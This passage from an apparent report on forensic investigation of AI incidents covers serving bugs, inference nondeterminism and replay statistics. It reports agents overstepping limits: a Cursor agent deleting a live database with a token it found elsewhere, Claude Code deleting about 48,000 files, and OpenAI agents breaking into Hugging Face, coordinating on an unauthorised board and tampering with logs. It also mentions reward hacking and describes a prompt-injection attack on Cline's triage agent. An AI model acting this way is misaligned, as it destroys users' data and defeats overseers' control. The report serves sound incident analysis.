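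The hardest bug to find was in the step that picks the next token. To save time, Anthropic's software used approximate top-*k*, which finds the most probable tokens without ranking all of them exactly. A fault in the compiler, the program that turns code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made this method return completely wrong results, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations.

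An earlier workaround had been hiding the fault. Anthropic added it in December 2024 after noticing that the most probable token sometimes disappeared. Engineers later traced that problem to a mismatch in precision. Some calculations used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they could rank different tokens first. In late August 2025 the engineers rewrote the code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround, which exposed the compiler fault. The postmortem dates this change to 25 August in one passage and 26 August in another.

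If a fault like this one had dropped "hold" from the list in the invoice case, the service would have rescaled what was left, and the probability of "pay" would have risen from 0.03 to

0.03 / (1 − 0.97) = 1

The assistant would have made the payment every time the fault occurred, even though the weights had produced the right probabilities. An investigator who ran the same weights on a machine without the fault would get "pay" in about three of every hundred runs and might attribute Tuesday's loss to bad luck.

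The bug could also disappear when engineers examined it, because its behaviour depended on which operations ran before and after it and on whether they had switched on their debugging tools. Live acquisition raises a similar problem. The code that showed the bug on TPUs gave correct results on ordinary processors, so moving the test there did not help. Anthropic confirmed the bug on Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it on Opus 3 because users' complaints were consistent with it. It never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4, even though it had the weights, code and hardware, but reversed the change there as a precaution.

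Anthropic's evaluations missed these problems, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still reaches a good answer. The results were also noisy, and the symptoms differed between platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's routine load change. The routing fault would also have been hard to detect because it was rare. When it affected 0.8 per cent of requests, someone sending 100 independent test requests had about a 45 per cent chance of never reaching a wrong server.

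Anthropic's privacy rules also slowed the engineers. The rules limit how and when staff can read users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback, so the engineers could not freely search the bad answers for a pattern. Examples that users sent in helped them isolate the bugs. A harmed customer can give an investigator the conversation, but only the operator can identify which server produced the answers.

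### Changes in the software around the model

Claude Code's performance declined again in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* states that the servers worked properly this time and that developers who called the models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected. This is good evidence that the weights were not the cause, because the same models worked normally without the Claude Code software.

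Anthropic found three causes in that software. On 4 March it had lowered the default "reasoning effort", which influences how long a model thinks before answering, from high to medium. Some users had been waiting so long that the program seemed frozen. Others then complained that Claude Code had become less intelligent, and Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April.

On 26 March, Anthropic introduced a bug in how Claude Code handled the model's earlier reasoning. The program normally sends this reasoning back with each request so that the model has a record of why it made its previous choices. Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. Instead, the program cleared it on every turn for the rest of the session. Without that record, the model repeated itself and made odd tool choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

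Because of this bug, a saved transcript could include reasoning that the model had stopped receiving. An investigator who replayed the whole transcript would give the model more information than it had at the time. The reliable record is the context window as the model received it.

The last change, on 16 April, added a line to the system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final response, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had found no harm. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a wider set of evaluations, removing lines of the prompt one by one, one of which showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April.

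Anthropic had trouble reproducing the reported problems at first. Two unrelated experiments hid the reasoning bug during testing, and finding its cause took more than a week. Many staff were also using builds of Claude Code that differed from the public one (InfoQ, 2026).

InfoQ also describes an audit by a user, Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 blocks of the model's reasoning. She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's account does not confirm all her findings, but the symptoms largely match. A customer can thus use its own logs to tell that a service changed, and roughly when, but would struggle to separate three overlapping changes inside the supplier's product from those logs alone.

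### What agents read and what they could reach

AI agents can do damage through the tools and passwords they can access. In December 2025, Cline, which makes an AI coding tool, set up an agent to sort the problem reports that anyone could post on its public project page. The agent ran on Claude and could execute commands, so a stranger could write instructions into a report and have the agent carry them out, an attack known as prompt injection. Because of a weakness in how Cline's automated jobs shared files, such an attack could expose the credentials Cline used to publish its software.

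A security researcher, Adnan Khan, warned Cline on 1 January 2026. Cline admits in its *Post-mortem* (2026) that it did nothing until Khan went public on 9 February, and that it then cancelled the wrong credential. On 17 February someone used the credential that still worked to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program, which installed a second AI agent on users' machines. The altered version was available for about eight hours. It was downloaded about 4,000 times, according to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026).

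Cline investigated the software itself by static examination. It hashed the main program, found it identical to the one in the previous release, and traced the harm to one added installation command. It also checked the releases from the whole exposure period against the source code or the records of authorised publication.

The part involving the AI is much less well documented. Cline explains what an attacker could have made the agent do, but does not reproduce the text the agent received or the commands it ran. LWN repeats a blog's account that the attacker got the credential through an injected report. An investigator could use Claude's weights to show that the model was vulnerable to such a trick, but would need the report and the agent's logs to show that someone had used it.

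Permissions were also central to an incident at PocketOS, a software company, in April 2026. According to heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, which follows the chief executive's account, an agent in Cursor's code editor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, had a problem with its credentials while working in a test environment. It decided to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, and found the access token it needed in an unrelated place.

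The volume held the live database. Abdelwahab explains on Railway's blog that the request had a valid token and that Railway's system carried it out like any other. Railway (2026) later noted that the token was long-lived and covered the whole account. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website could already undo the deletion for 48 hours, but deletions requested by a program took effect at once. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that Railway later recovered the data.

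*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) draws on research into human accidents to separate unsafe acts from the conditions that make them possible. The unsafe act here was the decision to delete, and an investigator with the weights could measure how often the model makes similar decisions. The conditions were a powerful token left within reach and a system that deleted immediately. By 1 May Railway had extended the 48-hour delay to deletions requested by programs, so an investigator arriving then would have found a safer system than the one the agent had used.

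In a case from September 2026, the reported cause was the layout of a disk, which no copy of the weights would contain. A developer had asked Claude Code to rebuild a test copy of a project, and 614 of the folders in the copy were pointers to working files. While clearing up, the agent followed the pointers and deleted about 48,000 files that it should have left alone, according to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026). It also damaged the project's version history, which an investigator would normally use to reconstruct what had been there. The developer said that ten earlier tasks had gone smoothly. The report rests on one person's post, which has since been removed.

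Another agent reportedly deleted a finished television season from a production server, according to *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* (Tom's Hardware).

### Who investigated, and which cases became public

GPT-4o's sycophancy is the only incident that a company has both explained in detail and clearly attributed to the weights. This doesn't show how often weights are the cause, because companies choose which failures to explain and how fully. OECD's *Grok Chatbot Malfunctions, Sends Gibberish Responses to Users* (2026) reports that xAI acknowledged a temporary bug after Grok sent users gibberish in August 2026. A temporary bug could mean a bad set of weights or a faulty server.

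Known incidents probably over-represent causes outside the weights. An engineer can find a changed line in a prompt, delete it and watch the behaviour stop, which is easy to explain publicly. A fault spread across billions of numbers is harder to identify. A company may also prefer to blame a stray edit rather than invite questions about how it trained the model. Most of these cases came to light because many people complained at once. A single wrongful payment would not draw many complaints, and its cause might never be found.

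In most of these cases the company investigated itself, using evidence that outsiders could not check. One exception came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026. Two staff members of METR, an independent evaluation group, and a contractor from Redwood Research examined what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, reports that about 1,200 agents used the board and that they tried to tamper with logs. Even this inquiry depended partly on the company's choices, because OpenAI had defined the incident as running from 7 to 13 July.

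The weights may also have mattered a good deal in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI concluded that it was as much a failure of alignment (the agents did not behave as their developers intended) as of security. The behaviour had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier, CyberScoop reported in August 2026. Snapshots of the weights from those months might show when the tendency developed, but they would not contain the message board, where one agent's discovery served as instructions for another.

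Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, object to this way of describing the case. The US Federal Trade Commission, a Senate subcommittee and several state attorneys general have opened inquiries into it. Nguyen and colleagues argue that investigators who focus on the model's behaviour and neglect the environment the company designed and its managers' decisions may end up building the company's defence. The same applies to GPT-4o. The fault was in the weights, but OpenAI's decision to release the update despite its testers' doubts was also part of the cause, and the evidence for that would be in meeting notes and emails.

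| Incident | Where the cause was | Would the weights alone be enough? | What else an investigator needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o sycophancy, April 2025 | Weights | To show the behaviour, yes; to explain it, no | The earlier version, training records, release times |
| Grok and South Africa, May 2025 | System prompt | No | The prompt's wording and edit history |
| Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025 | Old instructions added by other code, with a possible contribution from training | No | The full instructions and the posts in each thread |
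| Grok 4's surname and opinions, July 2025 | Search results and the model's own habits | No | The searches and the pages they returned |
| Claude's serving bugs, August–September 2025 | Routing, server configuration and compiler | No | Routing records, the serving code and the same type of chip |
| Claude Code's decline, March–April 2026 | Default setting, handling of past reasoning, system prompt | No | The exact build and the context the model received |
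| Cline's altered release, February 2026 | Untrusted text and excessive permissions | No | The problem report, the agent's logs, credential and release records |
| PocketOS deletion, April 2026 | The agent's decision, a powerful token and immediate deletion | No | The agent's context, the token's permissions, Railway's settings at the time |
| Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | Alignment and security, according to OpenAI | No | The message board, the agents' logs, earlier snapshots |

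## Why can the same weights and the same prompt give different text?

Bugs caused the Claude servers to give bad answers in August 2025, but a service that works as designed can also answer the same prompt in different ways. It usually picks each token at random according to a set of probabilities, and those probabilities can shift slightly depending on the hardware and how busy the server is.

### The random draw

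The formula given earlier for token probabilities left out a setting called temperature, which the operator or the customer chooses. With temperature *T*, it becomes

*p*<sub>i</sub> = exp(*z*<sub>i</sub> / *T*) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*z*<sub>j</sub> / *T*)

where *z*<sub>i</sub> is the model's score for token *i*. Lowering the temperature shifts probability towards the tokens with the highest scores. Suppose the assistant is writing a note about a supplier's new bank details, and the next word could be "confirm", "check" or "update", with scores of 2, 1 and 0:

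| Temperature | "confirm" | "check" | "update" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 1.5 | 0.563 | 0.289 | 0.148 |

To choose, the software generates a random number between 0 and 1. At a temperature of 1, a number below 0.665 gives "confirm", a number from 0.665 up to 0.910 gives "check", and anything higher gives "update". The number 0.7 therefore gives "check" at a temperature of 1, but "confirm" at a temperature of 0.5.

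An investigator needs to know these settings before running a replay. The 3 per cent chance of "pay" in the invoice case assumed a temperature of 1. At 0.5 it would have been about 0.1 per cent, and at 2 about 15 per cent. Many services also use top-*p* sampling, which adds up the probabilities of the most likely tokens until they reach a set total, such as 0.95, and discards the remaining tokens before the draw. "Hold", at 0.97, would have reached that total alone, so the assistant could not have chosen "pay" with this setting.

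A formula generates the random numbers from a starting value called the seed, which determines the whole sequence. If the service recorded Tuesday's seed, an investigator can generate the same numbers again. Each number must also be used for the same token of the same request, which is harder to ensure on a shared server. If one sequence serves a whole batch, the number a request receives may depend on its place in the batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by giving each request its own random number generator state, which follows the request when it moves.

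SGLang, a widely used open-source program for serving language models, has another solution, which LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes. The program uses the request's seed to compute a random number *u*<sub>i</sub> for every token in the vocabulary. It then picks the token with the highest value of

*z*<sub>i</sub> / *T* − ln(−ln *u*<sub>i</sub>)

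The second term, known as Gumbel noise, ensures that each token is chosen with exactly the probability *p*<sub>i</sub> in the formula above. In practice, the method did not always make output repeatable. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Detent* that SGLang's seeded output changed in all 20 of their tests in which another request in the batch used a different sampling method.

Even a seed that works perfectly fixes only the draws. In the example above, the exact probability of "confirm" at a temperature of 1 is 0.66524. A draw of 0.6652 gives "confirm", but if the probability fell to 0.6651, the same draw would give "check".

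### Rounding at temperature zero

Operators who want repeatable answers often set the temperature to zero. The formula would then divide by zero, so the software skips the random draw and takes the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding. This removes the randomness of the draw, but the text can still vary because the scores can differ between runs.

Computers store most fractions as floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of significant digits, and they round after each addition. The order of the additions can therefore change the total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post that the AI company published in September 2025, illustrates this with two sums, in which 1e20 means 1 followed by 20 zeros:

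(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

In the first sum, 0.1 is so small beside the large number that rounding removes it. In the second, the large numbers cancel before the computer adds 0.1.

Language models usually calculate with much coarser numbers than these. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a common 16-bit format. The true total is 1.0043, but BF16 has no number between 1 and 1.0078125. Adding the two small numbers first gives 1.0078125. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1, and adding 0.0027 to that still gives 1. In FP32, a 32-bit format, both orders give the same result.

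### How a busy server changes the order of additions

An accelerator splits long sums among many small processors. Modern software for generating text rarely adds their results in order of arrival, although a common explanation for varying output is that it does and that this order is unpredictable. Thinking Machines Lab tested this explanation by multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, the most common type of accelerator, and got identical results every time.

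Running the same program twice on the same machine can give different output. In *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026), a model's output matched exactly at only 30 per cent of positions on a second run. The researchers traced the problem to one library's routine for attention, the step in which the model relates each token to earlier ones. When they switched that routine off, every position matched.

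More often, the order of addition changes because the batch changes. Zhao and colleagues give the example of two processors and a request that needs the sum of four numbers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. If the request is alone in the batch, the software splits the sum so that both processors have work, and computes (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*). With four requests in the batch, each processor can take whole sums and compute them as ((*a* + *b*) + *c*) + *d*. Rounding can make the two results differ.

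Engineers call code batch-invariant if a request gets exactly the same result whatever else is in the batch. Most fast code is not batch-invariant, so the number of other people using the service can change the last digits of a token's score. This matters when two tokens are almost tied. In one run by Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. In another run with the same prompt, "have" led by 46.65 per cent to 46.64. Greedy decoding chose a different word in each run, and the rest of each text depended on that word.

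*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that the dimensions of the batch affected the request under test, but the text of the other requests never did. For many models, an investigator could therefore repeat the calculation using a log of those dimensions instead of the other users' conversations.

The result can also depend on how the service divides up a request's own text. Xin and colleagues note that processing a prompt of 100 tokens and then generating 50 more groups the additions differently from processing all 150 at once. If an investigator feeds Tuesday's finished transcript to the model to see how likely "pay" was, the model processes all the text at once, so the probabilities may differ slightly from Tuesday's.

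### How much the text varies

Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect on Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large open model from Alibaba. The lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 different answers. The most common appeared 78 times, so two answers picked at random would have matched less than 8 per cent of the time.

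All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens, which included the date of Feynman's birth. At the 103rd token, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The larger group split again later in the text. When the researchers switched to batch-invariant code, all 1,000 answers were identical.

Queens is part of New York City, so that first difference was harmless. Xin and colleagues measured how often such differences affect the final answer. They gave two models 1,319 school mathematics problems with greedy decoding, at three levels of server load. Load alone changed the text on 790 problems for Qwen3-30B-A3B and on 484 for Llama-3.1-70B. It changed the final answer on 33 and 16 problems respectively, or about 2.5 and 1.2 per cent of the full set.

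Yuan and colleagues varied the hardware as well. They ran four models with greedy decoding in 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU (Nvidia's L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, the results in BF16 spread out as follows:

| Model | Standard deviation of accuracy (percentage points) | Average standard deviation of answer length (tokens) |
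|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 9,190 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 9,349 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 211 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 119 |

For 12 results to have a standard deviation of 9.15 points, the best and worst must be at least 17 points apart. But the test is small, so each problem is worth 3.3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 1.04 points. Individual answers varied much more than accuracy did. Over 90 per cent of the 500 problems produced different text in different configurations, compared with only 2.2 per cent in FP32.

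The outputs of the two DeepSeek models vary most in length. These are reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering, so an early change has more text to affect. Yuan and colleagues also measured how much the probability of the top token varied with each hardware factor separately. It tended to vary more with four GPUs than with two, probably because splitting the work further allows more orders of addition. It also varied more with small batches than with large ones, and slightly more on the A100 than on the L40S.

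An investigator's laboratory may well have different GPUs from the operator's. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared three Nvidia types, the A100, L40S and H100, using three models and four tests. Depending on the model and the test, the text differed between at least two of the GPU types for 31 to 100 per cent of problems.

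In the same study, test runs that continued past midnight used two different prompts, because the standard prompt template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date. This produced apparent hardware differences on up to 37.6 per cent of problems in comparisons that should have shown none. A replay on Friday would also use a different prompt unless the investigator set the date back to Tuesday.

### Why long answers rarely repeat exactly

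A small chance of a change at each token becomes a large one over a long answer. If each token has a chance *p* of flipping to a different one, and flips are independent, the chance that an answer of *L* tokens repeats exactly is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*L*</sup>

If each token has a 1 in 1,000 chance of differing between runs, a 1,000-token answer repeats exactly about 37 per cent of the time (0.999<sup>1000</sup>). A 100-token answer repeats exactly about 90 per cent of the time, and a 10,000-token answer about once in 22,000 attempts.

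The calculation treats flips as independent, meaning that a flip at one token doesn't change the chance of a flip at another. It also gives every token the same chance of flipping. In reality, most tokens are unlikely to flip, most flips happen at a few near ties, and some answers contain many more near ties than others. If the flips are concentrated in those answers, more than 37 per cent of all answers will repeat exactly.

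Cooper and colleagues checked a version of this formula against their measurements. They estimated *p* from the gap between the scores of the top two tokens and how much that gap changed between GPU types. The gap was below 0.1 at about 1 per cent of positions, so the top token there was at most 11 per cent likelier than the runner-up. In BF16, changing the GPU type typically moved the gap by 0.063. The formula is useful for rough estimates, though it typically predicted 1.5 times as many diverging problems as they measured.

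Once two answers to the same prompt diverge, they seldom match again. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server. The first few hundred tokens often matched, but after the first difference, most pairs had almost no matching tokens before the next difference.

In the invoice case, a probability of 0.97 for "hold" and 0.03 for "pay" corresponds to a score gap of about 3.5, more than 50 times the typical shift between GPU types. A shift of that typical size would raise the chance of "pay" from 3 per cent to about 3.2. Rounding at that token is therefore a very unlikely cause of the payment, and the random draw is a much better explanation. If the service was running at temperature zero, there was no random draw, and the investigator should look for an earlier near tie between tokens that changed the text that followed, or for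 a serving fault like the one in Anthropic's top-*k* code.

### When another customer's request matters

In some models, a stranger's request can do more than alter the rounding. A mixture-of-experts model contains layers made up of many smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. This saves computation, but a popular expert can receive more tokens than it has room for. Some systems therefore set a limit, which *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) defines as

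*C* = γ*N̄*

where *N̄* is the average number of tokens per expert and γ is a factor that the operator chooses. If too many tokens arrive, the system drops the excess, for instance by keeping the earlier ones and discarding the later ones. As *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* (2023) explains, if all of a token's chosen experts are full, no expert in that layer processes it.

The system may count everyone's tokens in the batch together, as in the designs that *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024) examines. Suppose a batch contains 80 tokens, the layer has eight experts and each token goes to one of them. The average is ten tokens per expert, and with γ at 1.2 the limit is 12. If 12 tokens from other customers are ahead of the employee's token at its expert, the layer drops the employee's token. A minute later, in a batch with different tokens, the expert might process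 it.

If a mixture-of-experts model drops tokens when an expert is full, an exact replay would need the text of the other users' requests as well as the dimensions of the batch, because the content of those requests determined which experts filled up. Obtaining that text raises privacy problems. An investigator should ask the operator early on whether the model drops tokens.

Many mixture-of-experts models can run without such limits. The Qwen model in the Feynman experiment is one of them, and it gave the same answer 1,000 times with batch-invariant code. With ordinary code, its output may still depend on the batch in the usual way. For example, Xin and colleagues found that the way serving software carries out the experts' calculations depends on the number of tokens in the batch.

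### What deterministic serving guarantees

Operators can now remove much of this variation. SGLang and vLLM, another widely used open-source serving program, both have deterministic modes that use batch-invariant code. LMSYS tested SGLang's mode in September 2025 by running the same prompts in changing batches, with 50 trials per test. One prompt gave 18 different outputs in normal mode, while each prompt always gave the same output in deterministic mode.

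vLLM's batch-invariant mode initially required Nvidia's H100 generation or newer, according to an early version of the documentation page *Batch Invariance*. By November 2026 the mode also ran on Nvidia's older A100 generation, AMD's Instinct GPUs and some Intel accelerators, and a separate version of vLLM supports it on Huawei's Ascend chips. It works with greedy decoding and with seeded sampling at temperatures above zero. The documentation still labels the mode a beta feature and lists the models on which developers have tested it.

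*Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines what such a mode should achieve. With the model and the set-up fixed, two requests with the same prompt and initial sampling state must get identical scores, down to the last bit, at every position that both reach. *Vosti* also tests whether this holds when the batch changes, when the software splits the prompt differently, when it reads text instead of generating it, and when it reuses cached results.

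For Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's mode passed all 784 comparisons. SGLang's did too with one attention routine, but with another it matched in only 3 of the 384 comparisons between reading and generating. For Gemma 3 4B, a Google model not on vLLM's list of tested models, neither program's mode fully passed any of the four tests. A mismatch in the last bit often leaves the text unchanged, but an investigator who needs an exact replay should first test the model and settings involved. Qin and colleagues also built their own serving program, Vosti, and proved that it meets the definition under stated assumptions, although it runs on only one GPU.

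A deterministic service can also be consistently wrong. Qin and colleagues point out that a program that always returned zero would meet their definition.

### What it costs

Batch-invariant code is slower because it can't adapt to the batch. In Thinking Machines Lab's test with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, a server answered 1,000 requests in 26 seconds with ordinary code and 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version. An improved version took 42 seconds, 62 per cent longer than the ordinary code. LMSYS reduced the average slowdown to 34 per cent in its own tests, but still recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

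Producing exactly reproducible output for one customer can also slow down other customers' requests. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together and generated 931 tokens a second. When one of the 11 required deterministic output, the whole batch had to use slower code, and the rate fell to 415. Their alternative, LLM-42, generates text with the fast code, then checks it by recomputing the tokens with additions in a fixed order. If a token differs, the system goes back to the last matching token and continues from there. It checks only the requests that need deterministic output.

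Two later systems make every request deterministic. CoRun, from Zhao and colleagues, processes each prompt alone and then pads the batch to a constant size while generating, so the order of additions stays the same. In their tests, it handled 15 to 324 per cent more work than batch-invariant code. Detent, from Xin and colleagues, keeps fast code that is already batch-invariant and stops the software from switching methods when the batch changes. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as normal serving, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes built into SGLang and vLLM. The largest figures come from overloaded servers with growing queues. Detent was about as accurate as SGLang's deterministic mode.

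An operator could reasonably accept an overhead of 4 to 17 per cent to keep determinism on for an assistant that makes payments. At least one developer has built determinism into its main software. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes batch-invariant code throughout the model's training and serving, with minimal loss of speed. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) finds that the output of image generators also depends on the batch, even with a fixed seed, and identifies no equivalent fix that had been evaluated.

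### Moving to another machine

These systems keep the output the same only within one set-up. Zhao and colleagues do not guarantee the same output across different hardware, software versions, number formats or ways of dividing the model among GPUs. With Detent, an investigator would also need the internal settings the operator fixed for that service, because different settings can produce different text.

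Cooper and colleagues have gone furthest towards making the text independent of the type of GPU. Their system, ReproFuse, stores the weights in 16 bits but calculates in 32, and it fixes the order of additions in the layers that do most of the computation. Across the A100, L40S and H100, the text matched on every problem in 11 of 12 combinations of model and test. In the other combination, the text differed on one problem, but the final answer was the same. ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, an earlier 32-bit method from Yuan and colleagues. Its output was tested only on models with up to eight billion weights, each running on a single Nvidia GPU, and whether the method works across manufacturers is still unknown.

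All these methods have to be in use at the time of the incident. If the operator of the invoice assistant used normal serving on Tuesday and switched to a deterministic mode on Friday, the investigator's replays would all give the same answer, but it might not be the answer the assistant gave on Tuesday.

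## What does a replay prove when it reproduces the incident, and when it does not?

Suppose the investigator in the invoice case loads the preserved weights, gives the model Tuesday's inputs 1,000 times and never sees it pay the stranger. The model could still have made the payment. Tuesday's response was one draw from a distribution, the range of responses the system could have given to those inputs, each with its own probability. Each replay is another draw, and 1,000 draws can easily miss a rare response.

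### How many replays it takes

If a behaviour has probability *p* on each run and the runs are independent, the chance that *n* replays all miss it is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If the behaviour occurs once in 10,000 runs, a set of 1,000 replays will fail to reproduce it about 90 per cent of the time. The investigator would need about 30,000 replays for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

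| How often the behaviour occurs | Chance that 1,000 replays all miss it | Replays needed for a 95% chance of one hit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in 100 | Practically zero | 99 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | About 300,000 |

The same formula gives an upper bound on the rate of wrongful payments when no replay produces one. For 1,000 replays, solving (1 − *p*)<sup>1000</sup> = 0.05 gives the rate at which there would be no wrongful payments only 5 per cent of the time. That rate is about 0.003, so the 95 per cent upper bound is about 0.3 per cent. (Dividing three by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer.) A rate of 1 in 10,000 is far below that bound, but it would still produce about 1,000 wrongful payments a day in a service with ten million daily requests.

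*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) studied this gap between small tests and large deployments. The researchers measured each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the query produces a given behaviour, and found that the highest probabilities in a test grow predictably with the number of queries. This let them forecast behaviour across up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

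A rare failure can be easy to reproduce. A rate of 1 in 10,000 across all traffic may mean that one request in 10,000 contains wording that triggers the failure every time, rather than that every request carries the same small risk. An investigator with the exact context of that request would then see the failure on the first replay, while one with a slightly different context might never see it.

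In the invoice case, the model had a 3 per cent chance of choosing "pay". If that figure is right and the replay conditions match Tuesday's, the chance that 1,000 replays would produce no payment is less than one in a trillion. An investigator who gets that result should conclude that the chance on Tuesday was much lower than 3 per cent, or that the replay conditions differ from Tuesday's.

All these figures assume fresh random draws. On a deterministic service with a fixed seed, 1,000 replays are the same run repeated 1,000 times.

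The number of replays needed also depends on where they start, especially for an agent that works through many steps. Suppose only one run in 50 reaches the stage where the assistant considers new bank details, and 3 per cent of those runs end in a payment. Starting from the employee's first instruction, the investigator would need about 5,000 replays for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one payment. Starting from the logged text just before the decision, they would need 99. The shorter replay gives a good estimate of how often the assistant pays once it reaches the decision, but doesn't measure how often it gets that far. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) uses the same technique to study a model's reasoning, keeping the text up to a chosen point and repeatedly generating what follows.

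### What a failed replay leaves open

The 0.3 per cent bound applies to the laboratory. Whether it also applies to the live service depends on how closely the laboratory resembles the service, which OpenAI has measured for its own models.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, cut real ChatGPT conversations off after a user's message and had a new model write the next response. They counted various kinds of misbehaviour in these responses and later compared the counts with what the model did in use. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the observed rates. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores a model). They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many.

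The conversations in that forecast came from an earlier model's users, which could have explained the error. To check, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. Most of the largest errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the replay and live environments, such as tools that behaved differently. Without those differences, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. An investigator whose replays underestimated the rate by a factor of 21 could find no payments in 1,000 replays even though the true rate was 6 per cent.

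A failure to reproduce the incident is good evidence against the claim that this model often makes such payments under these conditions. It does not distinguish a rare event from a missing email, an altered instruction, the wrong version of the weights or a faulty server. The replay could also fail because the assistant never made the payment and someone forged the log. The investigator can narrow down these explanations by restoring the missing pieces one at a time and checking whether the payments begin.

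### What a successful replay adds

If the replayed model pays the stranger, the investigator has shown that these weights can produce the payment when given this context. That refutes any claim that the model is incapable of it, and the operator can use the result to test a fix. The replay doesn't show that Tuesday's payment came about in the same way.

The payment could have been an unlucky draw, with a 3 per cent chance, or the result of a server fault like the one in Anthropic's token-picking code, which would have made it certain. If the fault affects one request in 10,000, then a million such requests produce about 100 payments from the fault and 30,000 from ordinary chance, so the fault accounts for about one payment in 300. If it affects 16 per cent of requests, it accounts for about 86 per cent of payments. The investigator's replays on a healthy machine would look identical at either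 fault rate, so only the server's own records could settle which explanation is more likely.

The number of attempts matters as much as the success. One payment in 1,000 replays is consistent with a payment rate anywhere from about 0.003 to 0.56 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. An investigator who reports the payment without the other 999 runs misleads the reader. A successful replay shows even less if the investigator has lost the fraudster's email and writes 50 substitutes before one works, because the one that works may be nothing like the original.

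A successful replay also does not show why the model acted. *Model Incrimination* points out that a worrying action can come from confusion or bad intent, and that behaviour alone cannot show which.

### Scoring the logged text

There is usually almost no chance of regenerating Tuesday's answer word for word. If its 200 tokens had an average log probability of −0.5, the probability of generating that exact answer again would be *e*<sup>−100</sup>, or about 4 in 10<sup>44</sup>. But if the service logged the answer, the investigator can instead feed the text to the model and, in a single pass, read off the probability it assigns to each token given the context and the tokens before it.

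Scoring can replace a large number of runs. If a payment depended on one token with a probability of 1 in 10,000, one scoring pass would measure that probability, whereas sampling would take about 30,000 runs to be likely to produce the token even once. But the pass covers only the logged wording. The model might also have reached the payment through many other sentences, and the investigator has to sample to estimate the total probability of the payment.

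Scores also help to identify which version of a model wrote a text, a real difficulty with products like Cursor's, where a new version may appear every five hours. For two candidates, A and B, the investigator adds up the differences:

ln(likelihood ratio) = Σ<sub>t</sub> [ln *P*<sub>A</sub>(token *t*) − ln *P*<sub>B</sub>(token *t*)]

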